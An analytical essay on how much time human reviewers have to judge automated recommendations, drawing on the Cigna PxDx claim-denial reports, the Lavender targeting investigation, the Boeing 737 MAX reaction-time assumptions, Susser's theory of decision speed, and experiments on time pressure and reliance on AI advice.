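# Human Decision Time and Meaningful Control under Automated Systems

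## Approving a machine's recommendation in seconds

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions about people and leave a person to approve them. An insurer's program recommends refusing a bill, and a doctor signs the refusal. A military program marks a man as a suspected fighter, and an officer authorises the strike. The decider is the person who must accept or reject the recommendation, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. Decision time is roughly how long the decider has to judge the recommendation before it is too late to stop its effect. It can range from a second or two to days. How much of it people need is a question for psychologists, engineers, lawyers and philosophers, because control over the outcome and blame for mistakes may both depend on it.

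Two reported cases, one from American health insurance and one from the war in Gaza, give disputed figures for how little time people can spend approving a machine's recommendation.

### Cigna's claims review

In March 2023 reporters for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article describes PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The software checks claims against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. Claims that match can be paid automatically. The software routes the rest for refusal as "not medically necessary", and a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signs the refusals. Former employees told the reporters that directors signed in batches and never opened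 the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about a hundred hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about forty hours at the same rate. A doctor who signs fifty refusals with one click has not looked at any of them for 1.2 seconds, so the average measures the pace of the work rather than the time anyone spent on a particular patient.

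The reasons for this pace were financial. The claims weren't urgent, since the patients had already had their tests. Under the older procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for inexpensive tests than to refuse them. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, told the reporters that manual review of every refusal would mean hiring many more doctors. In 2014, when Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list, they estimated that they would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

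Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through his employer, received one of the refusals, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally found in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor had consulted his records, so haste alone does not explain how Cigna handled his claim. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

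Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because of a review done after treatment. State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers nevertheless asked it for more information, as Becker's reported in *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. In its formal answer to a group of patients suing it, Cigna (2025) admitted that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing. They said directors could work efficiently because the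 coverage policies already drew on the medical literature.

The patients' suit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, has so far produced one substantial ruling, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 31 March 2025. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had offered uncontradicted evidence that PxDx never handled their bills. But it let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. The plans promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and the court held that their plain language conflicts with Cigna's reading, which it said would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court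 also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only competent health professionals refuse care as medically unnecessary, and observed that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage of an American lawsuit the judge must take the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna's doctors worked at that speed. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

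In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former medical director who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, says her superiors warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. She had been finding mistakes in files that Cigna's nurses had already reviewed. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the entry, which almost certainly spared the family a refusal. The mistake in this case was a nurse's, so a reviewer in a hurry can approve a colleague's error as easily as a machine's.

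### Lavender's target lists

The second case comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. The Israeli army used Lavender, an AI-based system, to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment identified the target as a senior Hamas operative. Sources told +972 that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

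According to the passage on checking that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that, in practice, staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, enough to confirm that the target was male. In another passage, which Common Dreams quoted, a source identified as B. said that a human being had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

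The twenty-second figure comes from one unnamed person's description of a personal routine, not from an average or a document like Cigna's spreadsheet. What that person checked is perhaps more telling than how long it took. +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, it would amount to some 3,700 people. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave two examples of such errors, a man who shares a name with a Hamas member and someone who has inherited a phone number. Confirming that the target is male would not catch the first error, or the second if the number's new owner is a man.

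The army rejects this picture, maintaining that the system's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the relevant definitions in international law. The same article cites someone in Israeli intelligence who had told Middle East Eye the year before that having a human review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". The army's account of what analysts are required to do and the +972 sources' account of what they habitually do could both be accurate, because an order to examine targets independently does not ensure that analysts have time to do so. However, the evidence for the habit is testimony from people whom outsiders cannot question.

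According to The Conversation, the United States military also supplies AI targeting, through Project Maven, that forces have used in the Middle East and Ukraine. A rushed approval can do far more harm in targeting than in insurance, because no later review can reverse a bombing, while an insurer can still pay a bill late, as Cigna eventually did for van Terheyden.

### Recommending systems and the people who approve them

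PxDx and Lavender are both recommending systems. Such a system applies a rule or a statistical model to information about a case and produces a proposed action, a category or a score, on which a person then has to act. The technology can be simple. PxDx, as its builders described it, is a list with a matching step, which is presumably why Cigna objects to the word "algorithm". It is still a recommending system because the software proposes a decision and a person, at least on paper, makes it.

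Engineers and military planners distinguish between having a human in the loop and having a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after the person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. A typical example is an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its operator intervenes. If the person is slow, distracted or unsure, the action is blocked in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

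Both cases formally have a human in the loop. Someone signed every refusal at Cigna, and according to +972, someone authorised each bombing. But batch approval makes the human's role more like that of a supervisor on the loop, because the effort falls on the person who objects. If one click approves fifty refusals, a director who doubts the thirty-first has to stop and single it out, or the click will approve it with the rest.

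Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss problems the system did not flag. A doctor who signs a mistaken refusal because the computer proposed it commits the first kind of error. The second kind is harder to notice. PxDx can pay matching claims automatically, so a reviewer who trusts it may never think to look for a claim it should have stopped. Automation bias concerns attention and trust, and it can occur even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

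A decider may also approve a bad recommendation for reasons other than trust in the machine. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they thought the system unfair to patients, and one called it "very frustrating", so they do not seem to have trusted it too much. Pressure from an employer can also make a recommendation hard to refuse. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, another large insurer, over software called nH Predict, which projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the software set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. More time per patient would not have helped an employee in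 that position refuse. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether a decider is biased, rushed or intimidated, because all three kinds approve nearly everything.

### The argument for reserving time

The worry that the two cases raise can be set out as an argument in five steps.

1. *Judging a recommendation takes time.* The decider has to take in what the system proposes, compare it with something else known about the case, and consider whether there is reason to refuse. How long this takes varies with the case and with the decider's experience, but according to this step it is never nothing.

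2. *A person who cannot judge the recommendation does not control what follows.* Control here means more than the ability to click. The usual term is meaningful human control: the outcome answers to human reasons, and someone can fairly bear responsibility for it. A decider who would have approved whatever appeared on the screen has, on this view, only the form of control.

3. *A person without control is not fully responsible.* The word "fully" leaves room for partial blame, for instance for having taken the job or for keeping quiet about its pace. If the decider is not responsible and nobody else steps in, a responsibility gap opens: a harm for which no one can fairly answer, although it seems that someone should.

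4. *People made to decide, or to be decided about, without such time are less free.* This covers both parties. The decider must put a name to judgements that he or she had no chance to form. The affected person lives under a power that nobody stops to exercise with that person's case in view. One tradition in political philosophy, republicanism, understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. In those terms the affected person could be less free even when the decision turns out to be correct.

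5. *The time should therefore be reserved by rule.* Reserved time is decision time that a rule or a design guarantees, so that workload or a superior cannot shorten it at will. With this step the argument passes from what is the case to what institutions ought to do, and it asks for more than a generous schedule. A medical director whose employer happens to allow ten minutes per claim has decision time, but it is not reserved, since the employer could cut it to ten seconds next month.

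## What decision time is and how to measure it

The argument for reserving time starts from the claim that judging a recommendation takes time. To check this claim for a particular job, an investigator has to know how much time the decider has and how much the case needs. The clock starts when the recommendation arrives and stops when nobody can prevent its effect any more. This span is the decision window, W. The decider cannot spend all of it judging, because three other things use up part of it:

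- *n*, the time that passes before the decider notices the recommendation and turns to it
- *i*, the time it takes to get information about the case, such as opening a patient's file
- *x*, the time it takes to carry out a refusal, such as entering an override or recalling an aircraft

Decision time, R, is what remains:

R = W − (n + i + x)

If J is the time that a sound judgement of the case needs, the first step of the argument requires that R ≥ J.

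Suppose a bank's software will release a payment after ten minutes unless a clerk stops it. The clerk reaches the alert after three minutes, spends four minutes finding the customer's records, and needs one minute to enter a stop. That leaves two minutes for judgement. If finding the records takes seven minutes instead, R falls to minus one minute, and the clerk could not stop the payment in time even if the right answer were obvious. Either a longer window or faster access to the records would give the clerk more time.

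The formula subtracts the time needed to refuse rather than to approve because the argument is about whether the decider can say no. Refusing often takes longer, as it would under Cigna's batch signing.

The formula treats each activity as starting when the last one ends, although people start judging while they read. To avoid counting the same seconds twice, *i* should cover only searching and waiting, and J should include reading. The formula also ignores how much the terms vary from case to case. Because of this variation, an average R that exceeds an average J proves little, and the share of cases in which R is at least J is more informative. J is the hardest term to measure because computer logs don't record it. Researchers can estimate it by giving people different amounts of time for cases with known answers, much as experiments on time pressure do.

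### Time available, time used and time reserved

R is the time available to the decider. The time used is the time the decider spends judging, and the time reserved is the guaranteed part of R. The three are easy to confuse, partly because logs and testimony usually cover only the time used.

The 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna and the 20 seconds reported for Lavender describe time used, and neither figure establishes how long the decider could have taken. To establish that, an investigator would need staffing figures, quotas or testimony like Debby Day's about pressure from her superiors. A reviewer with ten minutes may use five seconds because the case is easy or because of automation bias. When Cigna's lawyers pointed to the coverage policies, they in effect argued that J is small. Whether they are right depends on what is left for a director to judge, and an investigator cannot determine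 that by timing the directors.

The default at expiry is what happens when the window closes without an answer. Normally the system does nothing if a human is in the loop and acts if a human is on the loop. Some arrangements switch from one to the other. For example, if an office treats 48 hours of silence as approval, its reviewer is in the loop for two days, and then the system acts without anyone's input.

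The default also determines who is harmed when R is too short. If the action goes ahead, the affected person suffers the system's uncorrected mistakes. If it doesn't, the harm falls on whoever would have benefited from a correct recommendation, such as a patient waiting for treatment, so inaction is not always the safe default. Under this default, a decider can also be tempted to approve quickly if colleagues are waiting for the action and blame the decider for the delay.

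### Two illustrations

Both of the following examples are illustrations with invented figures. In the first, four reviewers work seven hours each and have to get through 2,400 cases in a day. The time per case is

(reviewers × hours × 3,600) ÷ cases = (4 × 7 × 3,600) ÷ 2,400 = 42 seconds

This assumes that the reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. The reviewer's 42 seconds replace W as the practical limit, even for a case that arrives first thing in the morning and is due at the end of the day, seven hours later, because the other cases must be reviewed in the same hours. If opening a file takes 20 seconds, 22 remain for judging the case and carrying out any refusal.

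The average also hides the difficult cases. If 5% of the 2,400 cases need five minutes each, those 120 cases take up ten of the reviewers' 28 hours, which leaves about 28 seconds for each of the other 2,280. A reviewer who takes proper care over one case therefore has less time for the others. If the log shows a steady 42 seconds for every case, probably nobody is taking that care.

The second illustration adds a deadline and irregular arrivals. One reviewer handles cases in order of arrival and completes 10 an hour when there is work to do, so a review takes six minutes on average. Let μ be the number of reviews the reviewer can complete in an hour and λ the number of cases that arrive in an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory, which mathematicians label M/M/1, gives

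average time from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

share of cases that take longer than d hours = e^(−(μ − λ)d)

With six arrivals an hour, the average is 1 ÷ (10 − 6), a quarter of an hour. For a 30-minute deadline, d is 0.5 and the share that misses it is e^(−2), about 14%.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision | Share missing a 30-minute deadline |
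|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 78% |

The review takes six minutes on average in every row, and the rest is waiting, which is part of *n*. At nine arrivals an hour, most cases miss the deadline even though the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day. Random arrivals come in bunches, so cases queue at some times and the reviewer has none to review at others. Going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds less than 6% to the workload but doubles the average total time.

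The reviewer could respond by working faster. To bring the share of missed deadlines back down to 14% with nine arrivals an hour, he or she would have to complete 13 reviews an hour, which cuts the average review from six minutes to about 4.6. Managers can therefore reduce the time for judgement by enforcing the deadline, without ordering anyone to think less.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews short and a few very long, and that the reviewer finishes every case, even a late one. The arrival rate λ must also stay below the review rate μ, or the queue grows without limit. Real offices depart from all of these assumptions. Several reviewers sharing one queue can handle bunched arrivals better than one person can, and people tend to hurry when they see a backlog, so delays may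 be shorter than the model predicts and reviews more cursory.

### The four-second pilot

In both illustrations, the length of a review is given. In practice, someone has to estimate it, and designers can satisfy R ≥ J on paper by assuming that people are quick. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner is a well-documented example.

The Boeing 737 MAX carried a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It acted without first recommending anything to the pilots, which put them in the position of a human on the loop. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing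 a total of 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an unexpected activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew, and would respond within four seconds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The four-second figure came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. An international review quoted in the report looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

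Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In November 2012 one of its engineers reported on simulator sessions with two test pilots. One pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people and destroy the aircraft. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the fault quickly enough. Six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second finding, but the committee found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA. The simulated fault occurred during a tightening turn, so the ten-second figure does not measure the time pilots had to respond on the two flights that crashed.

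In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, also found that Boeing moved the stabilizer in the simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the same false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In terms of the formula, Boeing tested pilots with a small *n* and a small *i*, while the crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

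"Reaction time" also needs a careful definition because pilots can start correcting a movement before they understand what is wrong. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after the movement ended, or about twelve seconds after it began. The Lion Air crew corrected more than twenty such movements. Both crews reacted, but neither immediately carried out the runaway-stabilizer procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves the stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched it off after the second activation, with the aircraft still out of trim. A different Lion Air crew, flying the same aircraft on its previous trip, switched off the motor after several activations and landed safely.

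Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect, CBS News reported. But they followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating such assumptions and re-examine the ones its guidance already permits. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA eventually aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

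Estimates of decision time for other jobs can go wrong in the same ways. Tests should include whatever else will demand the decider's attention, and if a single late answer can do great harm, the slow responders matter more than the typical one.

### Susser's four dimensions of speed

The formula covers one decider and one recommendation. Daniel Susser's *Decision Time* (2022) uses "decision time" more broadly, to mean the whole way decision-making unfolds in time, including its effects on the people judged. It distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

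Duration is how long it takes to reach a decision. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, produces its score instantly from a long questionnaire. Susser's main point is that the behaviour being judged also has a duration. He imagines a tweet that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" It looks like a threat until later posts reveal that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party. Spending an hour on the first message would not help a moderator, because the information needed to understand it does not exist yet. This is a useful correction to the formula, because a long *i* may be due to a slow records system, which engineers can fix, or to events that have not happened yet, which the decider can only wait for.

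Timing is about whether the judgement comes before or after the act. A lock prevents entry, while a fine punishes it afterwards. Fast software makes prevention possible in cases that call for judgement on the spot, as when a bank halts a suspicious payment or a filter blocks a post just after the user clicks. Susser worries that prevention will become the default simply because it is technically easy. He draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that near-perfect enforcement entrenches the errors of badly written rules and removes a practical check on government. Such enforcement can also block conduct that the supposed victims would have tolerated, such as sharing a song whose owner welcomes the publicity.

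Frequency is how often the judgements occur. For an ankle monitor that checks whether someone has left home, more frequent checks only make the alarm more precise. A credit score, by contrast, is meant to summarise a person's conduct over a long period. Susser argues that if every new piece of data changes the score at once, the assessment becomes a series of tripwires, and people have less chance to make up for a mistake. More frequent judgements also leave reviewers less time for each case. In the first illustration above, a system that flagged people twice as often would cut that time from 42 seconds to 21.

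Lived time is how people experience being judged. Susser speculates that people need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or challenge it. The formula measures only the decider's time, so an institution could satisfy R ≥ J and still leave the affected person no chance to respond.

He then describes four normative effects of changing these speeds. *Disruption* replaces an existing norm about how fast something should happen. Americans expect criminal trials to be speedy and legislation to be slow, so a tool that accelerates both may improve one and damage the other. *Re-calibration* shifts the balance between competing values, often without anyone announcing it. When Indiana automated enrolment for welfare benefits, the contract's key performance measures included call-centre response time but not the accuracy of decisions, according to Virginia Eubanks, whom Susser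 cites.

*Displacement* moves a burden to another part of the process. Social media companies saved time with automated moderation, then had to build slow, expensive appeals procedures to deal with its errors. Cigna's claims review fits this pattern only in part. The company expected few appeals, so patients who never appealed, rather than an appeals department, would bear the burden of most mistaken refusals.

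*Temporal fairness* concerns whose cases get more time. Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an additional layer of review by better-trained staff before removing their posts, while ordinary users got what The Wall Street Journal called "a kind of rough justice". Lenders install devices that disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment, mainly in the cars of people with poor credit. An average across all cases would hide this inequality, so any measurement of R should also compare groups of affected people.

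Susser sets no threshold for how fast is too fast, and he says he is not arguing that speed is bad. Most of his examples concern systems that decide by themselves, so they provide little evidence about people who approve recommendations. He states that more time and effort generally produce more accurate decisions, citing Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. This empirical claim may not hold for someone checking a machine's answer.

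### Time as part of agency

*Latency and Human Agency* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that latency, the engineer's word for the delay between a command and the system's response, helps to constitute agency, meaning a person's capacity to act. On this account, the rhythm of action and response affects what people come to intend and whether they experience the result as their own doing. The system is therefore not a neutral channel for an intention they have already fully formed. The article rejects the view of time found in both the formula and Susser's scheme, which treat it as something that surrounds a decision and can be longer or shorter.

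The article distinguishes three regimes. In *delayed mediation*, the system responds slowly enough for the user to notice. The user has to wait, check whether the command registered and perhaps try again, so their attention moves from the task to the tool. The article compares this with Martin Heidegger's account of the hammer, which a carpenter hardly notices until it breaks. In *immediate mediation*, the system responds as fast as the user acts, and the user stops noticing the tool, as in Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of the blind person who feels the world at the tip of the cane. In *anticipatory mediation*, the system acts before the user has fully decided what to do. For example, a search engine completes the phrase, or workplace software loads the probable next step.

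These regimes depend on the task rather than on fixed numbers of milliseconds. A delay that is acceptable when retrieving a file could be disastrous when controlling a machine remotely. The article argues for protecting a "human interval" in which people can hesitate, reinterpret what they are doing and stop, but not for slowness everywhere. According to the article, emergency care often requires minimal delay, while legal reasoning and collective deliberation may require pauses.

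The formula does not account for anticipatory mediation. W begins when the recommendation arrives, but by then the system has already selected one option and put it in front of the decider. Suppose two doctors each have five minutes to review a claim. One reads the file before seeing the software's proposal, while the other opens a file already headed "refuse". They have the same R, but the second doctor may never seriously consider paying the claim.

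The article also cites research on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. This feeling is often stronger when the effect follows promptly. A responsive screen could therefore make reviewers feel more in control even as their decision time shrinks. This is a reason not to measure R by asking reviewers how in control they feel.

The theory fits the approval of recommendations less well in other respects. Delayed and immediate mediation both describe how quickly a machine responds to a person, whereas a reviewer at an insurer has to respond to the machine's recommendation. A slow interface would affect that reviewer mainly by increasing *i* or *x*, which the formula already subtracts.

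The theory also seems hard to falsify. The regimes are ideal types, and a delay belongs to the delayed regime if it becomes meaningful within the action, so an observer who disagreed about a particular case would have nothing to measure. The claim about anticipation could be tested, though the article does not propose a test. An experimenter could give every reviewer the same R and vary only whether the recommendation appears before or after the reviewer records a first opinion. If both groups accepted the same number of wrong recommendations, the order would not matter for this purpose. If the group that saw the recommendation first accepted more of them, R ≥ J would not be enough to ensure a sound judgement.

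Even then, the article would not specify how long the interval should be for an insurer or an army. It leaves the length to the needs of each practice, so whoever sets a minimum for a particular job still has to estimate J.

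## Does more time improve people's judgement of a recommendation?

The first step of the argument claims that judging a recommendation takes time. If so, people given more time should judge better, at least until R reaches J. Researchers have tested this by setting countdowns, making people wait and changing when the advice appears.

More time might affect people's judgement in three ways. They might get more answers right overall and reject more of the wrong recommendations, but they might also reject more of the right ones, which would be a drawback. Many studies measure only one or two of these effects.

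For a yes-or-no decision, a short equation links the three. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use a version of it. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that the decider accepts, and r the share of wrong ones that the decider rejects. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a system is right nine times out of ten, the rate +972 reported for Lavender, and extra time raises r from 48% to 67%. Accuracy rises by 1.9 percentage points, because only one recommendation in ten is wrong. If the extra time also makes people doubt good advice, so that a falls by slightly more than two points, the gain disappears.

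However, overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally. An army that most wanted to avoid wrongful bombings could accept more missed targets in exchange for a higher r. Extra time could therefore be worthwhile even if a study finds no gain in overall accuracy.

### Catching wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Participants first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

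The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. They also counted how often participants who started on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each condition.

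Time pressure made people rely on the advice more, but it did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. When they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. With so few cases, the researchers did not test whether this difference was due to chance. With only nineteen cases per condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on how often people were misled. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the risk of being misled when the AI is wrong is higher. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' time pressure in practice comes from heavy caseloads rather than a countdown.

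An older experiment by Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time rejected wrong advice more often. The researchers recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice questions with feedback, participants answered 36 questions while seeing an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each question and could not move on early. In eight questions, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with its opposite. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend was an increase of about one percentage point per additional second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the true effect could be very small.

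On the other 28 questions, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra seconds did not make them reject advice indiscriminately. But judging from the reported accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on about a quarter of these questions too. Even if every disagreement was justified, participants accepted at least three-fifths of the wrong predictions.

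This is probably because they had learned to recognise the planted errors but not the others. Extra time helps someone who knows enough to see the mistake, but an officer whose screen shows nothing that reveals it needs more information instead.

Other studies measure decision time without controlling it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with AI support. Longer decision times were associated with lower odds of correctly relying on the AI (odds ratio 0.58) and higher odds of correctly relying on oneself (3.09). In the equation, a fell as r rose. This may be because people take longer over cases where they already doubt the AI. When the researchers raised the stakes, participants took longer, but the link between time and correct self-reliance almost disappeared.

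Explanations written by language models can also make people take longer to decide without improving their judgement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when its prediction was wrong. People took much longer to answer in the "extreme persuasion" condition, but accuracy did not meaningfully change across the conditions. Presumably they spent some of that time reading the argument for the recommendation. An auditor who saw long reviews in the log of such a system could easily mistake them for careful ones.

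### Overall accuracy and right advice

Rastogi and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment to test whether allocating time better could raise overall accuracy. They recruited 479 people for the same task and gave the AI less information about each student than the participants had, so that people could contribute something the AI lacked. One group worked without advice and had 25 seconds per question. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction and had an average of 17.5 seconds per question. One of these had 17.5 seconds for every question, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The remaining two had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these two also saw a label stating the AI's confidence.

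All five groups answered between 61% and 62% of the questions correctly, and the AI alone scored 60%. Differences appeared only on questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. On those questions, the group with 25 seconds and the confidence label answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 37.5% for the group with 25 seconds but no label. The two groups that averaged 17.5 seconds scored about 36%. If the trend from the first experiment had held, the additional 7.5 seconds would have added roughly seven points, but they added about one. The label may therefore have mattered more than the time, although no group had the label with ordinary timing.

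The unlabelled group, which had 10 seconds for the short questions, agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, while the constant-time group agreed with 88%. The researchers had expected people with 10 seconds to agree more often. They suspect that participants came to distrust the AI because they got long periods only when it was likely to be wrong. A schedule that gives doubtful cases more time can therefore affect how people treat the other cases.

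The pathologists were slightly less accurate on average under time pressure. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. This difference was significant in a one-tailed test of the unaided round, but the main analysis of both rounds found no significant effect of time pressure. With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI's advice may have made up for some of the lost time, but practice may also have helped, because the round with the AI always came second.

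More time can lead people to accept advice more often. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine providers, describes an earlier experiment in which participants with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's. This seems to contradict the pathology result. One possible explanation is that people need time to move away from the answer they start with, and that participants in this experiment started with their own answer while those in the pathology study started with the AI's.

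The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that time pressure slightly increased over-reliance on advice that came after a first answer. They caution that the result probably depends on how much pressure people felt before and after the advice, two phases that Cao and colleagues had studied separately. A single figure for R doesn't show how time is divided between these phases. If two people each have a minute, one may spend most of it forming a view and the other most of it reconsidering one.

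### Waiting and thinking first

A wait may have no effect unless people have something to do during it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for "cognitive forcing". The term comes from medicine, where it refers to devices such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs that interrupt quick judgement. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

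When the AI misidentified the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing only partly offset the harm from the wrong suggestion.

Across all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of design, at 56% and 57%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy on the other three-quarters from about 72% to 67%. They seem to have made people doubt some good advice as well as bad, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

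The 30-second wait did not differ significantly from the other forcing designs. This does not prove that waiting works as well as answering first, because the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People could also look at the meal during the wait, and the researchers expected them to use that time to form their own guess. The researchers took the idea from a 2019 study by Park and colleagues that tested a slow algorithm, and they cite it as evidence that such a delay can improve accuracy.

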